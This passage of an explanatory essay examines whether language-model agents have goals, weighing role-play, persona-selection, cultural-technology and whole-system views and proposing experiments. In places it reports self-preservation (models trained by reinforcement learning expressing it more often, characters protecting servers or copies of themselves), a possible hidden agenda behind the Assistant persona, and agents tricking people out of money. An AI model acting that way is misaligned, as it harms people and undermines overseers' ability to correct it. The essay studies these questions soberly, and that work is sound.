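The second reply is a short version of a view that Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) set out two months later in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. They mainly discuss base models, which have only learned to predict text. Much of that text is about people who want things, and to continue it well, a model has to produce what someone with those wants would write next. They therefore separate the simulator, which is the model and the software that samples its tokens, from the characters it produces. In their view it is "role-play all the way down", because a character can appear to have goals but the simulator has none, and no hidden agent with its own agenda is playing the characters.

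The same physical laws govern a mouse looking for cheese and a cat chasing the mouse, but the laws have neither animal's goal. Similarly, one model can write both sides of a negotiation, so the goals in its text need not be its own. A base model is also trained only to predict existing text, so its training never rewards it for the effects of its output.

Shanahan and colleagues illustrate the view with 20 questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it. A person would pick an object and stick to it, but the model only gives answers that fit the earlier ones. If the user gives up, asks for the object and regenerates the reply, the model may name a different object that fits equally well. Shanahan and colleagues suggest that the model's character is unsettled in the same way, and that each new piece of text narrows the range of characters it could be playing.

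They also mention that letting the model record the object in a hidden monologue would easily fix this. Current agents do something similar whenever they write a plan. Once "move the meeting to Friday at four" is in the context, later calls tend to follow it, so an agent's goal can be much more settled than a chatbot's choice of secret object.

The main weakness of this view is that companies don't deploy base models as agents. Shanahan and colleagues concede that the distinction between simulator and character may start to break down after reinforcement learning. They cite an experiment in which some forms of this training made models express a desire for self-preservation more often. They still think calling this role-play is more useful than taking it literally.

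Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) extend the idea to trained assistants in *The Persona Selection Model*. In their account, a model learns to simulate many characters during its initial training, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, a user who talks to Claude is talking to something like a character in a story. This account explains why an assistant can behave consistently even when the prompt barely describes it.

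Some evidence also comes from inside a model. Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of research articles from Anthropic, describes patterns of activity linked to a child speaking and to the Assistant playing a role on request. When researchers strengthened one of these patterns in a Claude Haiku model and asked its age, it answered "I'm 5 years old!" instead of identifying itself as an AI. The character therefore depends partly on the model's internal state, which researchers can change without changing the prompt. But an age is much simpler than a goal, and the experiment didn't test whether the model would act like a child over a long task.

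### A technology for using what other people know

Farrell, Gopnik and their co-authors think that even talk of characters directs attention to the wrong place. They argue that someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants and the workers who rated the model's outputs, and that the machine only mediates between them. By the same reasoning, an agent that checks Friday's calendar before it picks a time is passing on what many people have written about arranging meetings.

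Farrell and colleagues trace the temptation to see chatbots as agents to storytelling, in which people have always used invented characters to pass on information. They call chatbots the successors of Hercules and Peter Rabbit. People also talk about markets and states as if they wanted things. Real agents, by contrast, perceive and act on a changing world, build models of it, revise those models as evidence comes in, and devise new goals. Farrell and colleagues accept that an artificial system could do all this one day, but they don't expect it to come from making current models larger.

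Farrell and Shalizi (2026) add the technical argument in *AI as Social Technology* that a finished model is not itself an optimizer, meaning a procedure that searches for the option with the best score. Developers use an optimizer during training to adjust the model's parameters. Farrell and Shalizi also cite research suggesting that models become less coherent the longer they reason, and that making them larger doesn't readily solve this.

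This counts against the idea that a model relentlessly maximises something, but having a goal doesn't require maximising. Farrell and Shalizi themselves draw on the economist Herbert Simon, who argued that people usually settle for an option that is good enough. Someone who moves a meeting to the first free hour on Friday isn't optimising, but still has the goal of moving it.

The cultural-technology view is most convincing about where a model's knowledge comes from. It explains less about how a model picks its next call after an unexpected error. People also learn from their culture how to arrange meetings, but that does not mean they have no goals when they arrange one. Agents with tools now act on a changing environment and respond to what they find, so the view's strongest remaining argument concerns whether they devise new goals, since the user still supplies the task in most deployments.

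### The assembled system as the agent

In *AI Wellbeing*, philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini attribute the goal to the whole system. They compare the language model to a person's cerebral cortex, which does most of the thinking but is not the person. Their main example is the agents that Park and colleagues placed in Smallville, a simulated town. Each agent starts with a written backstory and keeps a file of its observations, and each night it uses its language model to plan the next day.

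One agent's backstory included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The software gave the model this goal along with a summary of the agent's important memories, and the model wrote a plan. The agent then met every resident of the town, invited them, asked what activities they would like and used their answers to plan the party.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini check this system against standard theories of belief and desire:

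- On the philosopher Jerry Fodor's theory, beliefs and desires are states that have meaning, cause behaviour and mostly fit our everyday explanations of what people do. A sentence about the party in the agent's memory file seems to meet all three conditions.
- On Robert Stalnaker's, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. The agent's invitations fit this too.
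- The agent also passes Dennett's test, because the goal of holding a party makes sense of what it does.
- Some theories require conscious experience, such as a disposition to feel pleasure at the thought of the party. If the system isn't conscious, it has no desires on these theories.

They think the assembled agent is a better candidate than the model alone, because its behaviour is steadier and it clearly stores its beliefs and desires as sentences. But the model alone may meet part of the standard. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that language models satisfy key conditions of several theories of internal representation. They treat dispositions to act separately, and tools and a harness should make the most difference to those dispositions.

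A defender of the role-play view could accept all the facts about the party. Given text that says the agent wants to hold one, the model continues it as a character with that wish would. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini would call the result a desire because it does what a desire does. Both sides accept this account of the mechanism, so their dispute is about what it takes to have a goal.

Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, avoids a yes-or-no answer by measuring agency along five dimensions. Applying them to the meeting agent shows what the harness adds:

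| Dimension | What it measures | What tools and a harness add |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Whether the system seeks certain states in many situations | Outside states to seek, such as a meeting in a dry room |
| Autonomy | Whether it can start acting and learn without intervention | Scheduled runs, though someone has to schedule them |
| Efficacy | Whether it affects the world without a person carrying out its output | Direct changes to the calendar |
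| Planning | How far ahead it can make connected decisions | Stored plans and repeated calls |
| Intentionality | Whether it acts for reasons it can reflect on | Probably little |

Adding software to a language model changes its efficacy most. Dung says that a language model alone lacks even minimal efficacy, because a person has to act on its text. A system that acts under a person's supervision has some efficacy, and one that succeeds without supervision has a lot. Intentionality is much harder to add with software, since in Dung's account it may require a system to recognise its reasons as reasons and to approve or reject them.

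### Goals that training could leave in the model

Outcome-based training may also give the model goals of its own, which it carries from one prompt or harness to another. Few researchers seem to defend this view outright for current models. *Persona selection model*, Anthropic's summary of the work by Marks and colleagues, states it most clearly in recent writing, but as an open question about whether later training also gives models agency that doesn't depend on any character and goals beyond producing plausible text.

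*The Persona Selection Model* illustrates the alternatives with two comparisons. The model may be like a shoggoth, a monster from horror fiction, that wears the Assistant as a mask for its own reasons, or like an operating system that runs the Assistant without wanting anything. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their own account is.

The case for lasting goals starts with reinforcement learning, which changes the model's parameters, and those stay the same whatever the prompt. Dung, following the philosopher Patrick Butlin, argues that such training teaches a system to value useful steps, because it rewards actions whose benefits come only later.

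Plugin use is a modest example of a tendency stored in a model's parameters. *GPT-4 Plugs In* (2023) reports that, according to the software company Wolfram, ChatGPT had learned when to call plugins through training, which corrected an earlier assumption that OpenAI used only prompts. A tendency to call a calculator is not a goal, but training could store a more general tendency in the same way.

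This could matter more as developers do more reinforcement learning. A commenter on *The Persona Selection Model* mentions *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast in which reinforcement learning begins to have a significant effect as it comes to use more computing power than initial training.

Mathematics gives some support to the rival idea that reinforcement learning only selects among characters the model could already play. Suppose training maximises the average reward minus β times a standard penalty for moving away from the original model. The best possible result is then

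new probability of x = original probability of x × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where x is a complete attempt at a task, r(x) is its reward, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the original model keeps going after an error in 1 percent of attempts, and that this always earns a reward of 1, while giving up earns 0. If β is 1, the share of attempts that keep going rises only to 2.7 percent. If β is 0.1, it rises to 99.6 percent.

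Training can therefore make a rare behaviour almost universal without creating a new one. It also preserves the relative proportions of attempts that earn the same reward. If half of the successful attempts read like the work of someone who wants to help the user and half like the work of someone who wants a high score, the split will be the same after training.

However, developers often use a weak penalty or none, and they stop training before it reaches the best possible result. So real training can produce something that the formula would not. The K2-Horizon results fit both ideas, since most of the gain was in reliability but some was in new successes.

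### Three disagreements that evidence could narrow

The first disagreement is over whether playing a character with a goal differs from having the goal. It clearly does for a human actor, because someone who plays a thief has other wishes and acts on them when the play ends or a prop wallet turns out to be real. If a model has no other wishes behind the role, it is hard to see what the difference would be.

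Shanahan and colleagues suggest testing how settled a character is by regenerating its answers. If the model is making something up, the answers will vary widely, but a character with a fixed belief, even a false one, will give nearly the same answer each time. Researchers could test goals in the same way by restarting an agent many times from a point before it has written a plan, and many times from a point after. If the runs from before the plan pursue several outcomes and those from after it pursue only one, the written plan fixed the goal. This would show when the agent became committed to the goal, but not whether the goal is real in a deeper sense.

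The second disagreement is about whether the harness is part of the agent. This is partly a question of wording, but researchers can test where the information that directs the work is stored. They could give one agent's memory file to a different model and see whether the second model pursues the same goal. Menon and colleagues came close to this test when they had other models take over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had drifted from its goal. Some of those models in effect picked up the wrong goal from the record, but GPT-5.1 did not.

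Liu and Han's comparison of edited files somewhat favors the view that the goal belongs to the model. But all of their harnesses gave the model the same task, so the result provides little evidence about harnesses that store or rewrite the goal.

A system's boundary could also matter if an agent tried to preserve itself. Shanahan and colleagues point out that a character with this aim might try to protect the servers, every running copy of the model, only the current conversation, or a saved state to restart later. What it protected would depend on the idea of itself it was acting out.

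The third disagreement is whether a goal survives a change of prompt. In the trading tests, the GPT and Gemini models reliably switched goals when researchers rewrote the system prompt, which suggests that the prompt supplied the goal. Claude's shop suggests the opposite. Claude's willingness to please often outweighed the prompt's goal of making a profit, and Anthropic thought this willingness came from training. Both could be true if prompts supply specific goals, such as moving a meeting, and training supplies general ones, such as pleasing whoever is asking.

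A persistent goal could still belong to a trained character rather than to the model behind it. To tell which, researchers need to see what the model does when it writes as someone else. *Clement Dumas's Shortform* discusses an experiment by Marks and colleagues in which, on one interpretation, Claude's character steered the text toward an outcome it preferred even outside the Assistant's turn. If so, the preference persisted without the format that normally elicits the character. But the character may still have influenced the text outside that turn, so the result doesn't show that the model has a goal independent of every character.

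### Varying the model, prompt and harness separately

An experiment could use two versions each of the model, the prompt and the harness. Both models would start as copies of the same base model, but one would be trained only on examples and the other also on outcomes. One prompt would ask the agent to keep the guests dry, and the other would ask it to keep the meeting on Thursday whatever the weather. One harness would run a plain loop, while the other would save the first goal the agent receives to a file and add it to the context at every step. This gives eight combinations, or 400 runs if the researchers try each one 50 times.

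In every run, the forecast would show rain and the first attempt to change the booking would fail. The researchers would record which outcome the agent's later calls served. They would also change the prompt halfway through some runs, with these possible results:

| What changes | Goal comes from the prompt | Goal comes from the model's training | Goal depends on the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
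| Only the prompt | The agent pursues the new outcome | The agent still favours the outcome that training rewarded | The agent may keep the old outcome until someone updates the file |
| Only the model | The outcome stays the same | The outcome may change | The outcome changes if the new model uses the file differently |
| Only the harness | The outcome stays the same | The outcome stays the same | The outcome may change |

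Suppose 90 percent of runs move the meeting, and changing the prompt lowers that to 10 percent, while changing either the model or the memory file shifts it by only 3 percentage points. The prompt would then supply nearly all of the direction. If instead the outcome changed only when the outcome-trained model had the memory file, neither the model nor the file could explain the change alone.

The prompts in this experiment might hide a weaker goal in the model, so some runs should include a choice that the prompt doesn't settle. For example, two rooms could be equally dry, but choosing one would earn the agent a better rating. If one model chose the better rating across all the prompts and harnesses, its training would be the most likely source. Researchers could then ask it to write as a careless assistant who ignores ratings. The preference should disappear if it belongs to the usual Assistant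 character, but still affect the new character's choices if it belongs to the model.

Testing the cultural-technology view requires another variation of the experiment, because people have written so much about rain and meetings. The researchers could invent a tool whose effects resemble nothing in the training data and let the agent learn those effects by using the tool. If the agent is only reproducing familiar ways of arranging meetings, its calls should no longer serve the outcome in any combination. Success would show that the agent can do more than reproduce them, but not that it can devise its own goals.

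### Danger without an answer

A harmful call does the same damage whether a model held a goal, played a character or followed a habit. Shanahan and colleagues point out that if an agent with access to email or a bank account tricks someone into sending real money, it is little comfort to that person that the agent was only playing a role. They also warn that training data contains many stories in which an AI turns on people to save itself, so a model with real tools could act out that plot.

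People who deny that models have goals can still accept that connecting them to real controls can be dangerous. The person who told davidad that the model had no goals compared this to using a self-driving car, which can also be dangerous, but said this type of model could never take over the world. Farrell and colleagues describe harm from systems that nobody thinks have intentions. For example, before the 2008 financial crisis, central banks watched a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where instability was building up.

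The amount of access matters whether the goal belongs to the model, the prompt or the whole system. *GPT-4 Plugs In* notes that developers could already connect GPT-4 to almost anything through their own code, but plugins made this easy for people who couldn't program, so more people would do it. Limits on what an agent can delete or spend protect its users in all three cases.

How to fix an unwanted goal depends on where it comes from. If an agent keeps booking the wrong room because of its prompt, the user can rewrite the prompt. If the cause is an old plan in a memory file, someone has to correct the file, and a new prompt may not help. If the tendency comes from training, the developer may have to retrain the model, and other products that use it may have the same problem.
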